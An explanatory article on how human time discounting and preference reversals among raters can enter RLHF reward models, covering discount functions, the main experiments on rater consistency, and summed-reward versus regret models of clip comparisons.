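# How reward models handle human preferences over delayed and immediate outcomes

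## Human discounting and reward models: the background

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to the outputs of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answers. To train it, developers have people, called raters, compare two outputs and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give high scores to the kind of output that raters pick. Developers then train the other system, called the policy, to earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

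Raters do not always weigh the present against the future consistently. A person may prefer $100 in 36 days to $50 in 30 days, yet take $50 today over $100 in six days, although the larger sum requires six more days of waiting in both cases. A model trained on such raters' judgements may learn the inconsistency or average it out. It may also fail to separate the inconsistency from a different error, which arises when raters judge advice before anyone knows the results of following it. Most of the evidence on these possibilities is indirect, because it concerns simulated raters or language models' own choices between sooner and later rewards.

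Preferences can be inconsistent over time in several ways. The standard formulas were built to describe one of them, in which a person's preference between two rewards switches as both get closer.

### Three discount functions

Psychologists and economists describe impatience with a discount function, d(t), which gives the weight a person puts now on a reward that arrives after a delay t. If the weight for six days is 0.5, $100 in six days is worth as much to that person as $50 now. Researchers call that $50 the indifference point, and they estimate a person's discount function by finding indifference points at several delays.

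The oldest of the three functions in common use is exponential discounting, which economists take from Paul Samuelson's work of 1937:

d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.

Each further day of delay takes off the same percentage, whether that day is tomorrow or a day next year.

Hyperbolic discounting replaces the constant percentage with a falling one:

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt).

The number k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 0.2 per day, the first day of delay removes about 17% of a reward's value, while the thirty-first day removes less than 3% of what is left. Mazur proposed this version in 1987, and *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) describes it as the most familiar one among psychologists.

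Economists more often use a third form, the quasi-hyperbolic or β, δ function:

d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for every t above 0, with β below 1.

Here β is a one-time penalty on every delayed outcome, and δ works as γ does in the exponential formula. The penalty is a common way to model present bias, the extra weight people put on immediate outcomes. When β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

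Read and colleagues point out that the hyperbolic and β, δ functions differ over long delays. The hyperbolic discount rate falls towards zero, so a long delay may reduce an outcome's value little more than a medium delay would. The β, δ function keeps discounting at a constant rate, so even a very large outcome is worth almost nothing if it is far enough away. The β, δ function also doesn't specify how long "now" lasts, which could be a minute or a day.

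### A reversal in numbers

With the two offers above, a person with k = 0.2 per day values today's $50 at $50 and the $100 in six days at 100/(1 + 0.2 × 6), or about $45.50, so the person takes the $50. If both offers are moved 30 days later, the value of the $50 falls to 50/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about $7.10, and that of the $100 to 100/(1 + 0.2 × 36), or about $12.20, so the person prefers the $100. Only the delays have changed, not the person or the sums. As the days pass, the two values become equal when the $50 is exactly one day away, and from then on the person prefers the $50. This switch is called a preference reversal.

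The table sets the same four offers against other discount functions, with all values in dollars today.

| Discount function | $50 now | $100 in 6 days | $50 in 30 days | $100 in 36 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 50.0 | 45.5 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 18.5 | 34.8 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.88 | 50.0 | 46.4 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.90 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 2.12 | 2.25 |

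The β, δ discounter also reverses its preference, because β reduces the value of only the $100 when the $50 is immediate, but reduces the value of both sums when both are delayed. Neither exponential discounter reverses. The one with a discount factor of 0.88 chooses the $50 in both cases, and the more patient one, with a factor of 0.90, chooses the $100 in both cases.

Suppose a smaller reward S arrives after t days and a larger reward L arrives n days after that. An exponential discounter compares S × γ^t with L × γ^(t+n). Dividing both by γ^t gives S and L × γ^n, which do not depend on t. For any fixed γ, the choice therefore depends only on the two amounts and the number of days between the rewards, so the passage of time alone cannot change it. If the rewards are $50 and $100 six days apart, the discounter prefers the $100 when γ is above about 0.891.

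The proof assumes that one γ applies to both sums. In *In search of the preference reversal zone*, Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022) cite a good deal of evidence that people discount small amounts faster than large ones. With two rates, the exponential formula can also produce a reversal. Suppose the $100 keeps 88% of its value per day of delay and the $50 keeps 85%. The person still takes the $50 today, but when the $50 is a month away, it is worth 38 cents and the $100 is worth a dollar. A reversal therefore rules out exponential discounting at a single rate, but it does not by itself show that the curve is a hyperbola.

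### What people do in experiments

The algebra expresses a property economists call stationarity, which means that adding the same delay to two rewards should not change which one a person prefers. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) tested this in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*. They offered 36 subjects choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays to both. As the delays shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, describes a similar experiment by Green and colleagues (1994), in which people chose between $20 now and $50 in three months, and then between the same two sums with a week added to each delay. Adding an equal delay to both led people to switch to the larger sum.

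Two features of the design help explain why the count was so high, at 34 out of 36. One is how the questions were ordered. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* (Sharma and Khan, 2021) repeats a criticism by the neuroscientist Joseph Kable that the procedure could detect reversals only in the direction the theory predicts, so a subject's random wavering could raise the count but hardly lower it. To fix this in their own experiment, Sharma and Khan measured each participant's discount rate, built the choices around it, and mixed up the order so that they could detect reversals in either direction. Their 24 participants took the smaller, sooner sum 61% of the time when it was available at once, and 28% of the time when the same delay was added to both sums. The effect therefore also appeared under a fairer procedure, at least in a small sample.

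Kirby and Herrnstein's subjects also expressed all their preferences at a single point in time. Read and colleagues argue that only a study in which people choose, wait and choose again tests whether they abandon their plans, and they ran two such experiments by email. Respondents chose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one, mostly in gift certificates. They made this choice several weeks before the smaller payment was due and again immediately before. If people discount hyperbolically, most of those who change their minds should switch to the smaller payment, but in both experiments switches in the two directions were equally common. People did switch in the predicted direction in an earlier experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which used snacks instead of money. Many planned a week ahead to have fruit but took chocolate or nuts when the time came.

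The shape of the curve is also disputed. Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, found that hyperbola-like functions described individual young adults' choices between hypothetical sums of money better than exponential ones. Glautier and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of model could predict when preferences reverse. They estimated discount rates for each of 107 participants, separately for £820 and £1,000, used them to calculate the delays at which that person's preference should reverse, and then asked about those delays. They found little evidence that either kind of model could predict where reversals would occur. The hyperbolic models predicted somewhat better, but the exponential ones generally fitted the recorded choices more closely, contrary to the trend in earlier studies.

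The evidence that people favor immediate rewards when making choices in one sitting is stronger than the evidence that they follow any exact discount curve or go back on their plans about money as time passes. "People discount hyperbolically" is therefore too strong a summary. Choices made in one sitting matter most for reward models because raters work in much the same way.

### From comparisons to a trained system

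Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure in the form that later work on language models adopted. A system that learns by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to grade all of it would be too expensive. They asked people about less than 1% of the system's behaviour and trained a reward model to grade the rest.

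Training a reward model starts with people comparing pairs of examples. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a policy played Atari games or moved a simulated robot, and a program showed a rater two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long. The rater marked one clip as better, called them equal, or said that they could not be compared, in which case the pair was discarded. The raters were contractors who took three to five seconds over an average pair. With a language model, the pair usually consists of two answers to the same request. For example, if a user asks whether to take $50 today or $100 in six days, answer A might recommend the $50 and answer B might recommend waiting, and the rater picks one.

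A formula then links the choices to scores. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model after two statisticians who published it in 1952, is that

P(A over B) = logistic(b(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When the scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. As A's lead grows, the probability that the rater picks A approaches 1. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

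The rationality parameter b measures how reliably the rater chooses the higher-scored option. If A leads by one point, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing it when b = 1, more than 99% when b = 5, and 50% when b = 0. Comparisons alone cannot separate b from the scale of the scores, because a rater with b = 2 and answers one point apart behaves exactly like a rater with b = 1 and answers two points apart. Christiano and colleagues leave b out of their formula, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. They also assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. The predicted probability therefore never rises above 95%.

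Fitting the reward model means adjusting a neural network until its scores predict the recorded choices. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice. If the scores gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The program adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the total penalty. The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not affect it, and Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to an average of zero before using them.

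Research on discounting uses nearly the same method. To estimate discount rates, Glautier and colleagues put the difference between two values into a logistic rule, with a sensitivity parameter in place of b. But their values come from a discount function that takes the delay as an explicit input. A chatbot's reward model has no separate input for delay. It takes the text and returns one score for the whole answer, so a delay can affect the score only through the words that mention it. Christiano and colleagues add up the scores of the moments in a clip with equal weight, and note in a footnote that explicit discounting, or trying to infer the rater's discount function, would also have been reasonable.

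From the same labels, a reward model can learn a rater's preference reversal or average it away, depending on whether it registers the dates in the request. For example, a rater who values money hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per day, and chooses by the logistic rule with b = 0.1 per dollar of difference, prefers the answer "take the $50" about 61% of the time when the choice is between $50 today and $100 in six days. When both sums are a month further off, the same rater prefers "wait for the $100" about 62% of the time. A reward model that registers the dates can fit both results by scoring "take the $50" higher under the first request and "wait for the $100" higher under the second. Training does not penalize this reversal, because it compares scores with choices and never compares one request with another. If the model misses the dates and treats the two requests as one, the combined labels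 favor the $50 about 49% of the time, so it scores the answers almost equally.

Neither b nor the 10% allowance does much to filter out present bias, because both describe errors with no consistent direction. Present bias shifts choices towards the sooner reward whenever that reward is immediate, so a reward model that fits the labels well will reproduce the bias in its scores.

Real data add further averaging. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, explain that developers of language models usually pool the pairwise choices of many crowdworkers and train one reward model on them all, so patient and impatient raters share a single set of scores. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, adds that raters' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the usual method treats each label as independent.

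In the last stage, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Christiano and colleagues ran all the stages at the same time, sending new clips to the raters while the policy was still learning. According to Lambert and colleagues, developers of language models train the reward model first and then the policy. Reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, also written γ, but developers choose its value, and it is not an estimate of anyone's patience.

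This stage can also exaggerate the preferences reflected in the scores. The imaginary rater preferred "take the $50" only 61% of the time, but a policy earns a higher score by giving the higher-scored answer whenever it can. If training pushes hard enough, the policy will recommend the $50 nearly every time.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the raters' pairs. Training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed earlier copy of the policy. The method keeps the logistic formula but replaces each answer's score with the change in its log-probability since that copy. The policy therefore acts as an implicit reward model, and the raters' leanings about time can influence it in the same way.

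## Five things that look like inconsistency about time

A student has homework due tomorrow and an exam on the same material in three weeks, and asks an AI assistant for help. Answer A is a full solution, which gives the student a free evening. Answer B is a set of hints, which take the evening to work through but prepare the student better for the exam. A rater picks the full solution.

At least five kinds of rater would produce that label:

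- A steep but consistent discounter gives little weight to a benefit that comes three weeks after another, whenever the two fall.
- A rater whose impatience falls with delay picks the solution because the free evening is tonight, and would pick the hints for a homework night next month.
- A rater who has had a change of mind picked the hints for this same evening when asked a month ago.
- A rater who makes a foresight error cares about the exam, but wrongly expects a full solution to prepare the student just as well.
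- An unstable rater finds the choice fairly close, and might pick the hints if asked again on Thursday.

These raters call for different remedies. Better information would help the rater who makes a foresight error, and collecting the label several times would average out the unstable rater's wavering. Neither would change the steep discounter's answer. A developer therefore needs more than the label to choose a remedy.

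### Moving the dates

A second question in the same session separates steep discounting from falling impatience. Suppose the student decides today how the assistant should answer on a homework night 30 days away, with the exam three weeks after that and everything else unchanged.

Say the rater thinks the exam benefit would be worth three times the free evening if both came at the same time. If the rater discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 per day, a benefit three weeks after the homework night gets about 11% of the weight of one on the night itself. The exam benefit would have to be worth about nine times the evening for the rater to pick the hints, so the rater picks the solution whether the homework night is tonight or next month.

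A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day also picks the solution tonight, because the exam benefit would have to be worth 5.2 times the evening. For the homework night next month, the required ratio falls to (1 + 0.2 × 51)/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or 1.6. The exam benefit exceeds that ratio, so the rater picks the hints.

A rater who chooses the solution at both distances may discount steeply or may think the exam is unimportant. Moving only the exam distinguishes the two explanations. If the exam were the day after the homework night, the steep discounter would give it 90% of its full weight and pick the hints, while a rater who saw no value in the hints would still pick the solution.

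### Why one sitting cannot show a change of mind

A rater who picks the solution for tonight and the hints for next month has not contradicted anything, because the two answers concern different evenings. As Read and colleagues argued, only a second choice at the later date can show a broken plan. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that bear on this:

- Stationarity, the property that Kirby and Herrnstein tested, concerns a single day of asking: an equal added delay does not change the ranking.
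- Time invariance means that a person asked on a later day ranks options at the same distances from that day in the same way. Only the delays matter, not the calendar date.
- Time consistency means that a person asked on a later day about the same options, on the same dates, ranks them as before.

Halevy tested all three in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, where collecting a later payment cost students no extra trip. Students chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 paid one week later. The amount at which a student switched to waiting measures impatience, and each student gave three such amounts:

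- x_now, asked in week 0, with the $100 available at once
- x_plan, asked in week 0, with the $100 available in week 4
- x_later, asked in week 4, with the $100 available at once

Stationarity implies x_now = x_plan, time invariance implies x_now = x_later, and time consistency implies x_plan = x_later. Any two of these equations give the third, and Halevy proves that the same holds for the properties themselves.

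An experiment run in one sitting measures x_now and x_plan but not x_later. It can show that a person's impatience falls with delay, but researchers who predict a change of mind from these data are assuming time invariance, usually without saying so. The standard discount functions build in this assumption because they depend on the delay and not on the calendar date.

The assumption often failed. Any two of the properties imply the third, so each student had to satisfy all three, exactly one or none. Of 117 students in the main experiment, 41 satisfied all three and 24 satisfied none. Another 25 were stationary in week 0 but departed from their plans in week 4, so a one-sitting test would have missed their inconsistency. A further 15 gave different answers to the two questions in week 0 but kept to their plans, so a one-sitting test would have wrongly marked them as inconsistent. Only 12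 students satisfied time invariance alone, the case that hyperbolic and β, δ discounting describe, and only three of them were biased towards the present. A second version, in which students did not know in advance that they would choose again, gave broadly similar proportions.

Halevy suggests ordinary reasons for some of these patterns. A student may at first doubt that the experimenter will pay, and so prefer $100 today, yet be willing to wait an extra week in week 4 after learning that the payment is available. That student's answers in week 0 violate stationarity, but the student doesn't go on to break a plan. Another student may be short of cash in week 4. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 at every amount offered on at least one of the two occasions, and only four of them made time-invariant choices.

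A violation of stationarity is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the rater. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* goes further and holds that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, while time consistency has some.

To find a change of mind in the student's case, someone would have to ask the same rater twice, on 1 March and again on 31 March, about the same homework night on 31 March and the same exam on 21 April. If the rater picks the hints the first time and the full solution the second, their ranking of the same dated options has changed. Raters who label each pair only once can't provide this evidence, however many pairs they label.

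### When new information changes the answer

Even two sittings may not be enough to show inconsistency, because a person can learn something between them. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) illustrates this with Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, in which the share of healthy choices fell from about 50% when people chose a week ahead to about 20% when they chose on the day.

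Strack and Taubinsky show that entirely consistent people could produce both figures. On any given day, each person has an 80% chance of liking the unhealthy snack better by one unit, and a 20% chance of feeling so full that the healthy snack is better by five units. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack in advance, because the unhealthy snack's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Suppose 38% of people don't know in advance and the other 62% do. The share choosing the healthy snack in advance is then 38% plus a fifth of 62%, or about 50%. On the day, everyone knows how they feel, and 20% choose it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

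This example answers a common argument for interpreting reversals as impatience. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* argue that changing tastes should shift people's choices at random, but in many experiments the choices shift consistently in one direction. In one experiment, 60% of thirsty subjects chose juice immediately over twice as much juice in five minutes, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by another 20 minutes. The argument works if changes in taste are equally likely to favour either option. It fails when, as with the snacks, one option is usually slightly better and occasionally much worse.

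Strack and Taubinsky prove that, for choices between two options, a time-consistent person could show any pattern of revisions except always reversing the earlier ranking. So a student who planned to use hints could reasonably ask for a full solution after learning that two other assignments are due the same night.

Inconsistency is hard to identify partly because a choice shows which option a person preferred but not by how much. Strack and Taubinsky find that inconsistency becomes measurable when people can value the options in something that is worth the same to them on both dates, such as money far in the future. If a unit in the snack example is worth a dollar of such money, the unhealthy snack is worth 20 cents less than the healthy one in advance and still 20 cents less, on average, on the day, even though the majority choice has changed. For a present-biased person, the average price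 of the tempting option would rise as it became immediately available. A researcher could test the student for this by asking on both dates how much money, paid next year, the student would give up to have the full solution instead of the hints.

### Wrong predictions

A gap between the early price and the average later price could also come from a bad forecast. A student who plans to use hints may underestimate how long the homework will take and then have no time for them. Strack and Taubinsky note that researchers cannot identify forecasting errors such as the planning fallacy from changed choices either.

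A rater may also make a foresight error without any change of mind. If the rater expects the same exam mark after either answer, they see no delayed benefit in the hints. Even a perfectly patient rater would then pick the full solution, so the label carries no information about discounting.

The direct check is to ask the rater what mark each answer would lead to. A stronger check is to give the rater a reliable forecast on the same evening, for example that students who work from hints score 15 points higher, and then ask for the judgement again. Since the dates have not changed, a switch to the hints suggests that the earlier prediction was the problem. If the rater accepts the forecast and still picks the solution, they probably give the exam a low weight. A judgement collected after the exam is harder to interpret, because the rater now knows the mark but the free evening is also three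 weeks in the past, and either change could affect the choice.

That mixture appears in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which eight people rated their chatbot conversations and rated them again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the conversations captured, 69% concerned homework. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations rated twice, and fell in 32 of those 40. Participants said they changed their ratings because they had tried the advice or checked it against other sources. One had passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy with full confidence, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. These accounts suggest that new information, more than impatience, changed the ratings. The numbers are weaker evidence, because trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant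 change (p = .045), and the study had no comparison group of conversations rated again without a related email.

### How often raters disagree with themselves

Such a comparison matters because people often give a different answer the second time for no visible reason. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them, reports a test in which ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

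The choice in these pairs was not between an early benefit and a late one, so the disagreements show how much preferences between chatbot answers can change when delay is not a factor. The sample is small, and even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants may have switched to the other answer in fewer than 32% of comparisons, since that figure would also include any moves to "about the same."

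Raters can have a stable and fairly clear preference and still agree with themselves only 68% of the time. If a rater picks answer A with probability 0.8 each time, independently, they will make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of repeats. In the logistic choice rule, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to b(r(A) − r(B)) of about 1.39.

Suppose 100 raters judge the student's two answers a month ahead and 50 pick the hints. On the night, 16 of those 50 pick the full solution. A researcher who followed up only those 50 might report that 32% gave in to the present, but instability alone would produce that rate. Following up the other 50 would reveal the mistake, because about 16 of them would have moved from the solution to the hints. To support a claim of reversal, raters must switch more often than they do in plain repeats, and the switches must lean in one direction. If 30 raters moved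 to the solution and six to the hints, random wavering would be a poor explanation.

Judgements might also be less reliable on the night than a month ahead. More noise pulls the share choosing the hints towards half, so a fall from 80% to 60% could come from noise alone. Under the logistic rule, noise cannot push the share past half, so a fall from 80% to 30% would need another cause.

Halevy's data on money show why both checks are useful. Of the 61 students whose later choices differed from their plans, 37 had become less patient and 24 more patient, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. When Halevy allowed a difference of $1 between answers, the share of time-consistent students rose from 48% to 60%. But wavering does not explain everything, because the average amount students required to wait a week instead of taking $100 immediately rose from $103.68 in week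 0 to $104.92 in week 4, a statistically significant shift in one direction.

People can also make errors that tend in one direction within a single session. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, found that people whose choices look hyperbolic also tend to choose inconsistently, and that nearly the same pattern appears in tasks with similar calculations but no delay. Apparent declines in impatience may partly reflect difficulty with the problem. A researcher who changes the dates in the student's request should therefore also give the same raters some unchanged repeats and a similarly difficult task with no delay.

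The 68% figure doesn't hold for every kind of judgement. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay. Preferences may be harder to repeat than judgements of similarity, so a baseline should come from the same kind of question as the claimed reversal. For the student's request, some raters could judge the pair twice, three days apart, with the homework due "tomorrow" both times.

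*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with the instability by using only pairs in which raters had called one response much better. This limits its use for research on delay, because it excludes close calls, where a change of date is most likely to change the preference.

| Pattern | Signature in the data | Observation that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Steep but consistent discounting | The rater picks the full solution for tonight and for a homework night next month | Bring only the exam forward, to the day after the homework night, and the rater picks the hints |
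| Impatience that falls with delay | In one sitting, the rater picks the solution for tonight and the hints for next month | Move both dates equally; the shift exceeds that in unchanged repeats and is absent from equally hard tasks without delay |
| Change of mind about the same dates | The rater picks the hints a month ahead and the solution on the night | Ask the same person on both occasions, check for new information and wrong forecasts, and compare prices in far-off money |
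| Foresight error | The rater picks the solution and expects much the same exam mark either way | Give a reliable forecast on the same evening, with the dates unchanged, and the rater picks the hints |
| Random instability | Raters switch in both directions about equally often | Repeat the identical pair with the same delays and no new information |

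## Where time enters a reward model

When a rater picks the full solution over the hints, the training data includes the choice but not the reason for it. How the rater's attitude to time affects the reward model depends partly on what the model scores. If it scores each moment of a robot's behaviour, its formula can account for delay. If it gives a chatbot's answer a single score, delay can affect that score only through the words of the exchange or what the rater expected to happen afterwards.

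### Scores for moments and scores for whole answers

Games and simulated robots are control tasks, in which the policy acts one step at a time. In the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a clip had 25 steps and lasted 1.7 seconds. The reward model scores every step, and the general formula for a clip's score is

r(0) + γ × r(1) + γ^2 × r(2) + … + γ^24 × r(24).

Christiano and colleagues weight every step in a clip equally, which amounts to γ = 1. They say this could be read as modelling a rater who doesn't care when things happen within the clip. The choice makes little difference with clips this short, since even a γ of 0.99 per step would give the last step 79% of the weight of the first.

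Their instructions also discouraged looking ahead, since contractors had to judge only what they saw in the clip. In a task where a robot arm reached for a dot, contractors were to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance over one that was near for a while and far for a while, whether it started or ended near.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the most prominent work on language models used clips of length one, treating a whole answer as one step. The sum then has a single term, r(0), whose weight, γ^0, is 1 for every γ. Under this formula, a rater with γ = 0.5 and a rater with γ = 0.99 would produce the same labels, so the right γ couldn't be determined from any number of comparisons.

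Real raters' impatience still affects the score, but the model can link it to a delay only if the request mentions one. If the student mentions only "an exam coming up", one rater may picture next week and another next month. Their labels will differ accordingly, even though the model receives the same words.

Lambert and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, which comes from control theory, assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, whereas people's preferences change over time. Stating the dates in the request partly solves this problem, because each delay is then a different situation with its own score.

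### The policy has a discount factor of its own

Developers can give the reinforcement learning algorithm a different discount factor from the γ in the reward model's formula. Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 per step for Atari, a standard setting, and 0.995 for the simulated robots. At 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, or about 4.6 seconds of play. So although the reward model ignored timing within a clip, the policy discounted rewards quite steeply over a few seconds.

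These values are often chosen to make the computation work. Knox and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 in one experiment because a policy that never finished its task would otherwise accumulate an infinite penalty. They also note that reinforcement learning with deep neural networks currently needs discount factors lower than the task's true discount factor, a weakness they expect to be temporary.

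This discount factor has no effect in a language model if the developer treats the whole answer as one step. A developer who treats each word as a step could use it, but it would discount over words, not days. Suppose the score arrives at the end of the answer and γ is 0.999 per word. At the first word, the score of a 100-word answer keeps 90% of its value and that of a 500-word answer keeps 61%. This might make the policy write shorter answers, but it would not change the weight given to an exam three weeks away.

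### Three models of how people compare clips

Adding up the rewards in a clip implies that nothing after the final frame affects the rater's choice. This assumption is stricter than steep discounting, which would still give some weight to the second after the clip ends. Two alternatives relax the assumption by using the value of a state, V, which is the total reward still to come from that point.

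- **Summed reward:** the rater compares the total reward within each clip.
- **Regret:** the rater asks how far each clip fell short of the best possible behaviour. When outcomes involve no luck, regret is V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)), where V assumes the best possible behaviour from each state. The clip with less regret is better.
- **Reward plus expected end value:** the rater compares summed reward + V(end), where V is the rater's own estimate of the future, right or wrong.

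Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model and illustrated it with a car near a brick wall. The table extends their example with made-up numbers. Car A speeds towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. Car B starts out almost certain to crash but escapes with a scrape, the best result available. Car C is in no danger and takes a pointless detour.

| Clip | V(start) | Reward in the clip | V(end) | Regret | Reward plus end value |
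|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, about to crash | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| B, escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| C, needless detour | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Each model gives a different order. Summed reward ranks A first, then C, then B, because the crash lies outside the clip. Regret ranks B first and A last, because B's driver did as well as anyone could. Reward plus end value ranks C first, because it makes no allowance for B's bad start.

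For the student, summing reward over the evening favours the full solution because the exam falls outside that period. Both alternatives can favour the hints if the rater thinks that being better prepared by bedtime is worth the lost evening. The time until the exam then affects the comparison through V(end).

The result therefore depends heavily on whose V the formula uses. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the regret model goes wrong when raters misunderstand the environment. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it heads for the left edge. A learner that fits the regret model and assumes the rater knows the real grid infers that the left edge is itself valuable. With reward plus end value,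 the learner estimates the rater's V as well as the rewards, so the mistake can go into V instead of the rewards.

They tested this with two simulated raters who shared a goal on a five-by-five grid but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered nearly the same rewards from both, though it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning slowed when the raters put larger values on end states. It sped up when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the value of the end state, V(end), then cancels out.

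Separating beliefs from rewards in this way would only partly help with the five raters described earlier. Steep discounting and a foresight error both shrink the advantage in V that a rater sees in the hints. Marklund and Van Roy define the rater's underlying goals in the limit of no discounting, so their model doesn't represent impatience separately. It could keep both influences out of the learned rewards, but it would not show which one had affected the raters.

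### Do people look past the end of a clip?

Knox and colleagues collected the best evidence on this question. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid where every move had a price in dollars. The participants then compared three-step clips. After excluding those who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 of the original 143 participants.

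The average log loss on choices held out from fitting was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to assigning the subject's actual choice a probability of 54% and 56%, so the regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

A more flexible version, with the weight of each part fitted to the data, reached 0.55. With the reward inside the clip weighted at 1, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94 and that of the start state −0.53. Summed reward would require 0 for both. The 0.94 strongly suggests that people considered what would happen after the clip. The −0.53 is about halfway between the −1 required by the regret model and the 0 required by reward plus end value, so it isn't clear evidence for either. When the researchers used the preferences to learn rewards, however,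 regret matched or beat reward plus end value at every dataset size.

The subjects had learned the exact payoffs, and the future they were considering was only a few more moves of a van. The experiment shows that raters look ahead, but it didn't measure how they would discount an exam three weeks away.

Marklund and Van Roy also cite a finding by Christiano and colleagues that learned scores gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. This is weaker support than it appears, because Christiano and colleagues offered that explanation for robot runs with 1,400 labels from a program that compared the true summed rewards, so human foresight can't have produced the effect. Their observation about the driving game Enduro is more relevant, because human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car before the pass had happened.

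Another weakness of summed reward is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether taking longer is good or bad. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, so the best policy is to hurry. If every step's reward rises by two points, the robot gains one point per step instead, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The comparisons come out the same in both cases because they depend only on the difference between the two clips' scores, and both scores rise by the same amount.

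This flaw was severe in the van experiment. Knox and colleagues rated policies on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. When they left out the pairs containing clips that ended early, the summed-reward model produced a policy that scored −12.7, while the regret model produced one that scored 0.999. With those pairs included, both models produced near-optimal driving from the full dataset.

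### When the assumed discount is wrong

Any of the three models can include discounting within the clip, and the learner then needs a discount factor γ. Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best when the learner uses the rater's γ both to fit the rewards and to train the policy. If the learner's γ differs from the rater's, the learner will still try to fit rewards to the labels, but those rewards may not lead to the behaviour the rater wanted.

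An example, not taken from their experiments, shows how this can happen. A rater with γ = 0.5 per step thinks a coin is worth 2 points and a battery charge 3. In one clip the robot takes the coin at once, and in the other it reaches the charger one step later. The rater values the clips at 2 and 1.5, and so prefers the coin. A learner that assumes γ = 1 can fit this preference only by giving the coin a higher reward than the charge, for instance 2 points and 1.5. When the coin and the charger are later equally close, the rater would want the charge, but a policy trained on these rewards takes the coin, because the learner treated the rater's discounting for delay as a lower reward for charging.

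Discounting again while training the policy would count the delay twice. If the policy's γ were also 0.5, a charge one step away would be worth 0.75 points, half its value to the rater.

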